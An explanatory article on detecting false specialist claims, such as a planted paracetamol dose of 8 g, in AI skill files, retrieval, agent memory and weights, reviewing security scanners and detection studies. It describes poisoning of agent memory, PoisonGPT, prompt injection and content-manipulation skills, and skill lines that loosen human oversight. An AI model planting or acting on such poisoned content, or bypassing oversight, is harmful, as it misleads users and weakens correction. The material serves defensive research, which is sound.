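# Detecting false domain content in AI outputs that contains no executable code

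## What false domain content is and where it appears

False domain content is a wrong statement about a specialist field, such as medicine, law or engineering, that reaches people through an AI system. Large language models, which power chatbots and AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and file systems), generate some of these statements and repeat others from material supplied to them. Whether mistaken or deliberately planted, the statements can do harm without any executable content, which is anything a machine runs, such as a script, a binary or code hidden in a model file.

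Suppose a company builds a health assistant and gives it a reference file on common medicines. The file contains the sentence "A healthy adult may take 8 g of paracetamol a day." This is wrong, because the usual limit is 4 g. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, last reviewed in March 2026, allows at most eight 500 mg tablets or four 1 g tablets in 24 hours, and adds that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. In the United States, where the drug is called acetaminophen, the FDA's *Acetaminophen* gives the same limit of 4,000 mg and warns that too much can cause liver failure and death. An assistant that repeats the file's figure recommends twice the maximum in a sentence that reads like ordinary advice.

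### Code, instructions and assertions

Code runs. An instruction directs a model to do something. An assertion states that something is so. The reference file could hold all of them within a few lines:

- Code: `print(tablets * 0.5)`
- Instruction: "Ask for the user's weight before you answer."
- Assertion: "A healthy adult may take 8 g of paracetamol a day." (Wrong; the limit is 4 g.)

Only the assertion can cause harm. The code converts a number of 500 mg tablets into grams, and the instruction is good practice because a light person may need less.

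Such mixtures are common. A skill file is a text file of instructions and domain knowledge that an agent loads to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, describes a folder with a required file called SKILL.md and optional directories for scripts and reference documents. Its examples of reference documents include one for finance and one for law. Definitions of a dangerous skill cover only some of this content. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious skill by code or instructions designed to induce harmful or unauthorized actions, and describes two channels that attackers use, one for code and one for instructions. The paracetamol sentence fits neither channel, which is roughly why security scanners, the programs that inspect files for malicious code, known vulnerabilities or hostile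 instructions, tend to let it through.

False domain content overlaps slightly with instructions and code. "Advise adults to take up to 8 g of paracetamol a day" is an instruction, and a line of code can set a variable for the daily maximum to 8, but both contain the same error, because the maximum is 4 g. In each case, a fact-checker needs to identify the claim, which is the smallest statement that can be judged true or false by itself. One sentence may contain several claims. For example, "Adults may take 8 g of paracetamol a day, in doses at least four hours apart" is wrong about the limit but right about the interval.

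### True is not the same as supported

People who check AI output often confuse whether a claim is true with whether the supplied source supports it. If the assistant reads the faulty file and answers "8 g", its answer is false even though the source supports it. If it ignores the file and gives the correct limit of 4 g from its training, the source doesn't support its answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating applications built on language models, describes the first kind of answer as grounded but incorrect and the second as correct but ungrounded.

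A claim can also lack support in more than one way. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, separates contradictions, such as a dose that differs from the guideline's, from unsupported additions, which are clinical claims that the guideline passages do not contain. For each of 2,989 questions on maternal and newborn care, the models received passages already graded as relevant, so failures could be attributed to the model rather than the search engine. Omissions and refusals did not count as failures. The test measures only support from the guidelines, which indicates truth only to the extent that the guidelines are right.

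Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. Let R be the reference, *a* the answer and *c* a claim in it. Write R ⊨ c when the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts the claim. Then there are two possible rules for marking an answer as bad:

- Faithfulness: mark *a* if it contains some *c* for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
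- Factual correctness: mark *a* if it contains some *c* for which R ⊨ ¬c, or some specific *c* (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

The faithfulness and correctness rules give the same result for a correct answer with no added detail, a correct answer with a false detail, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that isn't in the reference, which only the faithfulness rule flags.

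Both rules assume that the reference is correct, which is reasonable for the question sets they were written for but much less so for a skill file that a stranger uploaded. If R is the faulty medicines file, the correct answer, 4 g, contradicts the reference, so both rules flag it. The wrong answer, 8 g, passes the faithfulness rule. It fails the correctness rule only because of that rule's last clause, which someone can apply only if they know the real limit from another source.

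Papers define "hallucination" differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls conflict with real-world knowledge a factuality hallucination and divergence from the prompt or supplied context a faithfulness hallucination. Its example of the latter is a summary saying the FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article says the agency approved it. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) reserves the word for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data. By that definition, a model that repeats the false 8 g limit it learned in training is not hallucinating, even though the true limit is 4 g. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word broadly, for content that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. The broad sense is more useful for detection, provided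 it excludes statements that someone planted.

### Mistakes and plants can be the same sentence

A writer can easily reach 8 g by accident. The NHS allows eight paracetamol tablets a day when each holds 500 mg but only four when each holds 1 g, so someone who applies the "eight" to 1 g tablets gets 8 g, double the real limit of 4 g. A language model may also have introduced the error while drafting the file; Lamba and colleagues mention GPT-3 producing fluent but fabricated prescriptions from incomplete clinical prompts. A saboteur would write the same words, but that would be poisoning, which means deliberately placing false content in a model's training data, weights, memory or retrieved documents.

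A check that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish a deliberate error from an accidental one if the wording is identical. Evidence of intent comes from who uploaded the file, when the figure changed, and whether the same account altered other doses in the same direction.

Reviewers find intent hard to establish even when they can examine a whole package. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that an existing dataset labelled malicious and could confirm malicious intent in 95. They classified skills by intent and harm, calling a harmful skill with a legitimate purpose "risky" and one built to compromise its user "malicious". The paracetamol file could fit either category, depending on its author's intent, which the file does not reveal. Intent is therefore better left out of falsehood detection. It starts to matter after content is flagged, because a deliberate falsehood, unlike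 a mistake, is a reason to search for whatever else the same person wrote as well as to correct the file.

### Where the sentence can sit

False domain content is most visible in the finished answer. A checker has the text and usually the question. If it has access to the model, it can also ask the question again and compare replies, or read the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. It often lacks provenance, the record of where content came from and by which channel it arrived. If an answer gives 8 g when the limit is 4 g, the text looks the same whether the model copied the figure or made it up.

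In a skill file, the sentence is fixed, so a checker can read it before any user asks a question. But the package may contain little information about its origin. In the Agent Skills format, the author's name is at most an optional metadata entry, and the official validator checks the header and the naming rules but not the facts in the body. Agents also load reference files only when a task calls for them, so someone who tests the health assistant with questions about sleep or diet may never cause it to load the paracetamol page.

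Many assistants search a collection of documents and give the model the best-matching passages along with the question. A checker can therefore see a retrieved passage, usually its origin, and the other passages returned with it, and disagreement among them is a useful clue. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. If its evidence is the same faulty passage the assistant relied on, the check is circular and the verifier will approve the error.

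Once an agent accepts a false entry into its memory, the store of notes it keeps between sessions, that entry can return in every later session with a matching question. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, poisoned such a store with ordinary-looking conversation. In one planted entry, a user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant answers 15, when the right number is 20. The entry contains no command or hidden trigger. A checker of that system can read the entry, its timestamp and a trust label, which marks the user's own turns as internal and marks web pages, tool output and other agents' notes as untrusted. The label records only the channel an entry came through, so an entry with either label may be accurate or wrong.

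Provenance is harder to establish in shared memory, because it may depend on what agents report about themselves. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), the experimenters told agents to declare any shared belief that a new claim relied on, and agents running on Qwen models declared none for the 78 candidate entries they proposed in the basic configurations. None of the 1,695 false beliefs that entered memory was corrected, because none of the policies being compared retracted anything. A real memory without a retraction step would have the same problem.

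Training data is also text, and a developer can in principle search it before training starts. But there is too much to read in full, and outsiders seldom have access to it. False sentences in the data also do not correspond one-to-one with false answers. Lamba and colleagues trace hallucinations to the data, the training process and the moment of generation, and they accept that these causes compound, so a model can produce a wrong dose that no training document contained.

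False content is hardest to detect in model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because they contain no sentences to read. A checker has to question the model or study its activations, and will miss a false drug dose if none of its tests bring up that drug.

### Scores, thresholds and error counts

Whatever it looks at, a detector usually comes down to a score and a threshold. It computes a number for each claim, higher meaning more suspect, and flags the claim if the number reaches a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more false claims and also flags more true ones. An invented batch of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, shows how to count the results:

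| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and flags 80 of the false claims and 90 of the true ones. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flags, is 80% (80 of 100). Its false positive rate, the share of true claims that it flags, is 10% (90 of 900). Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, is 47% (80 of 170). Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are false, so the same detector would have lower precision on a batch with a lower base rate.

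Any one of these figures can look good alone. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the moderation engine of the skill hub ClawHub had perfect precision because it never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of 886 malicious ones, a recall of 7.4%. In *SkillSentry* (2026), the scanner SkillSpector had the opposite problem. It reached 100% recall on disguised attacks but also flagged between 80.00% and 93.18% of benign skills. On the skills that Yang and colleagues assembled, SkillSpector's false positive rate was much lower, from 7.0% to 22.2%, depending on its mode and underlying language model. A detector's error rate therefore depends on its settings and the test material.

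AUROC is the probability that a random false item gets a higher score than a random true one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three false claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true claims score 0.5 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible false-true pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A high AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user will face at a particular threshold.

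All of these measures depend on labels of which items are false, and confusing "true" with "supported" can badly distort those labels. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models, had a person label each for factual correctness, and then had seven language models label the same answers. When asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 marked 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, one of the small models, as hallucinations, a false positive rate of 98%. When asked about factual correctness instead, it marked 40 of them, or 27%, but it also missed 17 wrong answers, having missed none before. Claude Opus 4.7 marked only 28 of the 147 when given the support question, so how a judge interprets the question matters as well as how capable it is. Researchers routinely use automatic labels of this kind as ground truth for scoring new detectors. An AUROC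 computed on support labels measures how well a detector finds unsupported answers, even where the paper describes them as false.

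## What software security scanners check, and why a false sentence passes

A company vetting its medicines file before installing it would probably start with a security scanner, because several public skill hubs already run scanners on submissions. These usually combine several stages, from a quick comparison with known malware to a review by a language model. Suppose each stage receives the file from the earlier example, with its line of code, its instruction and its false daily limit of 8 g of paracetamol. The file is invented, so we infer its result at each stage from how the stage works.

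### Matching known signatures

A signature identifies something an analyst has already found to be malicious. The simplest kind is a hash, a short string computed from a file's bytes, which is the same for every identical copy. Other signatures are byte sequences that recur across versions of one malicious program. The scanner checks whether the raw file matches any signature in a catalogue. Hugging Face, a public host of AI models, runs the open-source antivirus program ClamAV on uploaded files. VirusTotal, a Google service, passes a file to many antivirus engines at once.

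Signature matching raises few false alarms but misses threats that aren't in its catalogue. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills and ran a dozen scanner configurations on them. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of the benign skills, but it caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. Among the malicious skills that the researchers collected from public repositories, it caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials.

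The medicines file passes because no malware catalogue lists it. An antivirus company could add the paracetamol sentence, but only after somebody recognised the error, and the entry would cover only that wording.

### Static rules and data flow

Static analysis examines a file without running it. The simplest static rules are text patterns for suspicious commands and phrases. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses rules from a Microsoft backdoor detector and from collections written in YARA, a language for describing malware patterns. Removing duplicates and unusable entries reduced the set from 115,209 rules to 58,674. A match on a standard system path counts as low severity, while sending out environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, counts as high.

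Rules of this kind also match many legitimate skills, since these often download packages and use credentials too. When Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's skill-scanner in its default configuration, it caught 91% of the malicious skills in their test but flagged 33 of the 60 benign ones.

Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. The analyser marks any value that comes from a sensitive source, such as a stored password, follows it through assignments and function calls, and reports a problem if it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a network request or a shell command. For example, a script might read a password into one variable, join it to some text in a second, and send the second to a website. The analyser would mark both variables and report the last step.

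In the medicines file, the code takes the number of tablets, multiplies it by 0.5 and passes the result to `print`, which only displays it. The paracetamol sentence contains no variable to follow and no suspicious command. The analyser would still miss the error if it were in the code. If a line set the maximum daily dose to 8, the analyser could trace the 8 through the program, but it would trace a correct 4 in the same way.

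### Reading the operations in a pickle file

Model files need a separate check because some can run code when a program loads them. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, stores an object as a sequence of operations for rebuilding it. One operation imports a function by name, and another calls it with supplied arguments. An ordinary model file imports functions that rebuild arrays of numbers, but a malicious one might import a function that runs shell commands.

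A pickle scanner reads these operations without running them, collects the names of the imported functions and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Hugging Face does this for uploaded pickle files and shows the imports to users. The scanner checks which functions the file would call when loaded.

The medicines file is plain text, so this stage doesn't apply to it. But the company might train its model on the file and save the result as a pickle. Training would change some of the numbers in the model, but the saved file would rebuild them with the same imports as before, so the scanner would give the same result whether the model answers 4 g or 8 g. This is also why PoisonGPT, a model that Mithril Security edited in 2023 to repeat a false fact, needed no malicious code. A newer format called safetensors removes the risk of code by storing only the numbers and a description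 of their layout, but those numbers can still produce a wrong dose.

### Running the file in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a suspicious file can run without reaching anything valuable. To test a skill, an operator installs it there, gives an agent a suitable task and records what happens. Truong-Le and colleagues record the actions the agent takes or skips for safety, the system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file), the network traffic and changes to files. They then use fixed rules to search the record for patterns such as a download followed by execution, a bypassed permission or an upload of private files.

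This is a strong test for malware. The researchers measured it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. On 140 skills, 80 of them malicious, a language model reached an F1 of 0.70 from each skill's content alone. Adding the sandbox record raised F1 to 0.85, and then adding the static findings raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 benign ones.

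To test the medicines file, the operator might ask the agent for the maximum dose of paracetamol. The record would show the agent opening a reference file and writing a reply, just as it would if the file gave the correct limit. "8 g" would appear in the agent's output, but Truong-Le and colleagues deliberately separate what an agent writes from what it does, because an agent can mention stealing passwords without stealing them. They also warn that one run without malicious activity doesn't show that a skill is benign.

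Guo and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they used a sandbox to confirm that their generated attacks worked. Code-based attacks left files, processes and network connections that the researchers could match against the expected behaviour, with a median of seven matches per skill. Attacks made only of instructions left no trace in the system calls, so the researchers relied mainly on a language model to judge the agent's reply.

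### Review by a language model

Several scanners now pass a skill's text to a language model. Yang and colleagues describe how Cisco's skill-scanner sends the contents in a single prompt and asks for security findings, each with a threat category, a severity rating and an explanation. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that gathers context, audits the skill and then reviews the candidate findings. The skill counts as blocked if the findings left after that review are severe enough.

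A language model can process the meaning of the paracetamol sentence, and a capable one probably learned the 4 g limit in training. But the scanner still tests whether the skill is malicious or exploitable, and a dose in a file about medicines gives little sign of either. Even a model that detected the error would have to classify it as a security problem for the scanner to block the file.

Reviewers often fail at that last step. Yang and colleagues examined 177 misses by skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a security audit. They ran the audit with three language models, so the same malicious skill could count more than once. In 151 of the misses, the reviewer had identified the harmful content and allowed the skill anyway. The most common reason, in 92 cases, was that the skill contained no executable code to carry out the instructions. In another 20, the reviewer treated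 manipulated output, such as an evaluation biased towards one vendor, as a quality problem. AI-Infra-Guard similarly found instructions to bias company valuations in a financial skill and dismissed them as a compliance issue. All of these were instructions to distort an answer, which are easier to notice than a wrong number on its own.

### Effects, policies and outside knowledge

A scanner can observe the effects of code and compare them with a policy. For example, the company might allow its medicines skill to read its own reference files but not to open a network connection. Any connection in the sandbox record would then break the policy, and nobody would need medical knowledge to see it. The paracetamol sentence has no effect until a model or a person believes it. Even then, the visible effect is an answer about a medicine, which the company installed the skill to provide.

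Judging whether the sentence is true takes knowledge from outside the file. Suppose a skill file states a tax threshold correctly in March, and the government changes the threshold in April. The file hasn't changed, so a program that examines only the file must reach the same verdict in both months, and one verdict will be wrong. Security scanners use outside knowledge, including signature catalogues and databases of vulnerable packages, but that knowledge is about software. The equivalent for medicines would be a table of maximum doses.

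Malware detection isn't exact either. No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Given any program P that doesn't delete files, we can build a second program that runs P and then deletes the user's files. The second program does harm only if P finishes, so a perfect malware detector would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

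Real scanners detect harm only approximately. Their rules flag patterns that often accompany harm, and their sandboxes observe a limited number of runs for a limited time, so they produce both false positives and false negatives. A malware scanner and a fact-checker test different properties, so even a more accurate malware scanner would not test whether 8 g is right.

### How often skill detectors are wrong

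Yang and colleagues measured the error rates of six detectors, four used by public hubs and two from the wider community. Their test set held 1,477 skills, 886 malicious and 591 benign. (The abstract gives the total as 1,147, which disagrees with the paper's tables and looks like a slip.) The best detector by F1 was skill-vetter running on the model Qwen3.6, which missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. The best of the detectors that hubs use was skill-scanner with the same model, which missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of benign ones.

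These totals don't show how much verdicts can change between runs. When the researchers ran AI-Infra-Guard three times with identical settings on skills from one set collected in public hubs, its verdict changed for 64.3% of them. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of roughly 85,000 skills on the hub ClawHub, so users can't learn much from one of its warnings.

The error rates also exclude dangerous mistakes by well-meaning authors. Yang and colleagues left out skills they call "Risky", which are harmful but well-meant, and "Suspicious" ones, whose intent was unclear, because the detectors don't distinguish these groups. Passing the medicines file would therefore count as an error if a saboteur wrote it. But if a pharmacist wrote it by accident, the file would not be in the test, so a detector could let it through and still have a perfect score.

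A detector might score lower for flagging dangerous advice. When SkillSpector flagged a trading skill because it lacked risk warnings and confirmation steps, Yang and colleagues counted the flag as a false positive. That is the right decision in a test of malice, but it means a good score is not evidence that a scanner catches unsafe content.

The benchmark by Guo and colleagues comes closer to false domain content, because it classifies attacks by where the harm is. Code injection puts it in executable code, prompt injection in natural-language instructions, and mixed attacks need both. The table gives each detector's recall on each type and its false positive rate.

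| Detector | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (rules and language model) | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Cisco skill-scanner (rules and language model) | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| Cisco skill-scanner (rules only) | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |

Recall drops slightly for Sentry's scanner and steeply for the others when the harm is only in natural language. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but the detailed results show 97.6% for that detector. Sentry's scanner ran on a different language model from the others, so the gap isn't due only to scanner design.

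The most relevant category is content manipulation, in which a skill injects biased or false content into an agent's output. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these skills, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. Sentry's scanner caught more than 91% of skills for every kind of behaviour, which shows that a language-model scanner can catch this kind of attack. However, it also flagged nearly a quarter of benign skills.

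Content manipulation in this benchmark still involves an attack on the agent. The researchers kept a generated example only if the evidence showed that it had changed the agent's behaviour or that the agent had recognised and refused it. The paracetamol sentence contains nothing for the agent to refuse. Recall for a plain false statement is therefore probably even lower than the benchmark's low figures, although the benchmark doesn't test that case.

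Filters built for hostile prompts did no better when Guo and colleagues applied them to skills. Llama Guard 3 caught 12.9% of the malicious skills. DataSentinel caught 99.7% but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign ones.

### Changing the question

A defender of language-model review could reply that these are early tools and that models, unlike text patterns, can work with meaning. Yang and colleagues' results support this for one dataset, in which the attacks were written in natural language rather than code. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of these attacks with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added, and SkillSpector's detection rate rose from 11.8% to 64.5%.

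Better prompts also help. Yang and colleagues told skill-vetter not to dismiss an attack because the skill lacked code, and not to downgrade deception or hidden manipulation of answers to a quality issue. They also added rules against common false alarms. Together, these changes raised the average F1 in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points. But the instructions about dismissal apply only after the reviewer has identified an attack, so they don't cover an innocent mistake about a dose.

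Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, tested how the model performs when it is asked a different question. They studied lines in skill files that loosen human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. Most such lines are there for convenience and contain no attack. The researchers labelled 400 lines, 61 of which loosened oversight, and ran Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector on the files that contained them. With GPT-5.4 as their language model, the two scanners' combined flags had an F1 of 0.36. The same model reached 0.65 when asked to classify the lines using the researchers' definitions.

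Most of that gain came from fewer wrong flags. Precision rose from 0.28 to 0.71, while recall rose only from 0.51 to 0.61, so the model still missed about 24 of the 61 lines. Sanko and Tian conclude that the question, rather than the model, limits the scanners. That seems largely right, but the inputs also differed. The scanners had to find problems in whole files, while the model with the new definitions received lines the researchers had already selected, which probably made its task easier.

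The experiment concerned oversight directives, not factual truth. A reader can tell from a line and its context whether it removes an approval step, but the paracetamol sentence and its context don't show whether 8 g is right. A model asked to check the dose would have to remember the limit from training or look it up. It would probably succeed for paracetamol, because so many documents give the limit. For a rarely used drug, or a tax rule that changed after the model's training, it may have no correct answer to compare with. A reviewer that checks facts therefore needs a reliable source of them.

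### Well-meant skills that make agents fail

Skills can also cause damage without any attack. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for tasks that an agent failed with one skill but completed with another skill or none. They varied only the skill and kept the task, agent, model, starting files and tests the same. Using the OpenCode agent with Claude Opus 4.6, they confirmed 125 such failures. They also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used more tokens and more time than in the comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled.

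Most of the 125 failures involved skills that were on topic, and only 2 came from applying a skill outside its scope. In 46 cases, the skill led the agent to use a wrong method, value, policy, programming interface or output structure, and in 36 it led the agent to leave out something the task required. One spreadsheet task required net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent subtracted imports from exports and divided by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so a figure of 5% would have appeared as 0.05. In the comparison run, it did multiply by 100. Like a doubled dose, a missing factor of 100 contains nothing for a malware scanner to match.

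These counts don't measure how many skills contain false statements, because a default setting or worked example can be correct in general and still produce a wrong value in a particular task. Only 38 of the 125 failures were identified by comparison with a run that used no skill. In the other 87, the agent succeeded with a different skill, so it may or may not have succeeded without one. The researchers selected these cases because something had gone wrong, and they used one agent and one model, so the numbers don't give a failure rate for skills in general.

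Dong and colleagues could identify the wrong values because every task came with automatic tests of the result. They also built SkillTriage, which uses GPT-5.5 to assign a cause to each failure. Its label matched the human one in 111 of the 125 cases, but it starts from pairs of runs that the researchers have already confirmed as a failure and a success. To catch the paracetamol error this way, the company would need a test question about the daily maximum, with 4 g as the correct answer.

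## Judging a statement by its wording and its source

The checks that take the least effort use only the sentence and, where there is one, a label for the channel it came through. They require no test question or table of correct doses. A style classifier scores the text by how it is written, and a provenance check ranks or excludes it according to the label.

### The limits of style

Developers train a style classifier on examples labelled reliable and unreliable. It learns which features are more common in each group, such as sensational adjectives, missing references or sales language, and uses them to score new text. This works to the extent that people write false and true content differently. A page selling a miracle cure may well have a distinctive style, but the false paracetamol sentence differs from the correct version by only one digit, so its tone, grammar and vocabulary are the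 same.

A classifier that uses only style must give the 4 g and 8 g versions the same score. On a batch of such pairs, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance. If it scored the 8 g version as more suspect, it would be using knowledge of doses rather than style.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, draws on earlier research into fake news to make the same point about claims in general. A claim's wording generally doesn't show whether it is true, partly because language models can write falsehoods in a truthful style. Checking the wording takes little effort, though, and may still help decide which claims to investigate properly.

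The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes detecting machine-written text as a direct defence against synthetic misinformation, but detection does not establish whether a statement is true, because a language model can write the correct limit and a pharmacist can get it wrong. If a company drafts all its reference files with a language model, a perfect detector would flag every sentence in them, including the correct ones.

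Style can also make a false statement more persuasive. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. They seeded the search results with documents that supported a false conclusion, and varied the documents' style. On average across six combinations of agent and model, the agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like academic papers, 53.0% when they looked like blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Anyone planting a false statement can choose its style, so a filter that prefers scholarly writing could make the statement more likely to be accepted.

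### Screening an agent's memory

In the agent-memory experiment that supplied the earlier Spotify example, Karunanidhi measured how a screener performs on false statements in ordinary wording. The figures come from a single-author preprint about the author's own system, an open-source memory store called Aegis, so they need independent confirmation.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in roughly 50 sessions of chat history. For each question, the store retrieves the 15 best-matching entries and a language model answers from them. Karunanidhi took 120 questions and had another model write a plausible wrong answer to each, along with three short exchanges asserting it. These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300 when they were added.

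A few false entries could do so much damage because they reused the wording of the questions. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries filled three of the fifteen places in the retrieved context.

Aegis screens every entry before storing it. Its four stages check for malformed input, for secrets such as passwords, for known patterns of hostile instructions and, using a language model, for anything else that looks like an attack. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which means hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the pipeline's recall was 0.832. It refused 0 of the 360 false entries. (The abstract pairs the 0.832 with a false positive rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words. The results table gives 3.5% for that configuration and 1.5% for the version without the language model.)

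The screener relied on recognisable patterns to detect injection attempts. Its check for secrets alone caught 62% of the attempts, because they contained strings that looked like credentials. A statement such as "You have 15 playlists on Spotify" contains no such string.

Karunanidhi argues that no content-only screener could do much better, since it would have to know the answer to spot the error. That seems right for the number of playlists a particular user has. It's less convincing for paracetamol's dose limit, which a language model has probably learned. The zero also comes from only one screener, although the argument is more general.

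### Ranking by trust label

If the screener can't keep false entries out, the store can still prefer entries from trusted channels when it retrieves them. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question. Trust depends on the entry's label: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal and up to 1 for system settings. The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count, respectively.

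If the smaller terms are equal, an internal entry starts 0.7 × w_t ahead of an untrusted one. The untrusted entry overtakes it if its similarity is higher by more than

margin = 0.7 × w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries, phrased like the questions, scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence, so they overcame the penalty. Accuracy was 0.317 with the ranking switched on, not significantly different from the 0.300 without it (p = 0.80).

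Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544, above 0.32. Accuracy rose to 0.475, still far below the original 0.850, and the larger weight had a serious drawback. The table shows why, using invented similarities that keep the measured gap of 0.32 between the false entry and the genuine one.

| Entry | Similarity | Score with shipped weights | Score with new weights |
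|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, internal | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False, untrusted | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Genuine, untrusted, perfect match | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

With the shipped weights, the false entry ranks above the genuine internal one. The new weights correct this, but they also rank a perfect match from an untrusted channel below a half-relevant internal entry. A memory of about 250 exchanges on related subjects nearly always holds enough half-relevant entries to fill the available places.

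Karunanidhi tested this by labelling the genuine evidence untrusted and adding no false entries. Accuracy was 0.8583 without the trust term but fell to 0.0417 with the new weights, because the store didn't retrieve the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model abstained in 96.2% of its responses, which is safer than inventing answers. A real system would rarely receive all its evidence through untrusted channels, but the loss should be roughly proportional to the untrusted share. If 10% of the evidence is untrusted, the system should fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

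In a more favourable test, 18.7% of the memory was harmless but labelled untrusted, and the false entries were added as before. The new weights raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. However, none of the harmless entries labelled untrusted held evidence for an answer, so excluding them only removed distractions.

The penalty may even suppress useful content more than planted content. In the original attack, false entries still filled 8.8% of the retrieved context under the new weights, whereas genuine evidence with the same label disappeared completely in the later test. This is probably because only the false entries copied the wording of the questions.

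*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a different ranking formula, which multiplies similarity by a reliability value for the type of source. If that value were 1 for internal entries and 0.6 for untrusted ones, the three entries in the table would score 0.50, 0.49 and 0.60, which puts the useful entry first and the false one last. But a false entry with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.54 and rank above the genuine internal one. The two untrusted entries carry the same label, so only similarity separates them, and an attacker can raise the false entry's similarity by copying the question more closely.

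Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved context untrusted entries may fill, so that they can't dominate it but aren't excluded either. Nobody has tested this on Aegis yet. Every such rule has to balance trust against coverage, a tradeoff that *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes for public information services. A curated collection has sources the service can trust but can't answer every question, while the open web covers almost anything but varies in quality.

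### Fact-checks and source warnings

A system can also give the model information about the source and let it decide. Schlichtkrull tested this for what he calls "attacks by content", in which someone misleads an agent with false or biased information rather than with instructions. He drafted 60 scenarios with Claude Opus 4 and edited them by hand, with ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Each scenario gave a model a user's task and a misleading document, such as an advertisement claiming steady monthly returns of 8–12% from cryptocurrency trading. The model had to decide whether to pass the document on to the user.

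Schlichtkrull ran the scenarios on 19 models. The averages below are calculated from his results for each model.

| Information added to the prompt | Average share passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 61.7–98.3% |
| Fact-check | 39.0% | 3.3–76.7% |
| Source warning | 15.0% | 0–50.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 0–31.7% |

For each document, Schlichtkrull prepared a sentence refuting it and a critical note on its source, and added both to the prompt, so the models didn't have to find or generate the fact-checks. The experiment therefore shows how models use a correct warning, but not whether they can produce one, which is harder. He notes that the best automated fact-checking systems of the time, which search for evidence and then judge the claim, got only 60–65% of real-world claims right.

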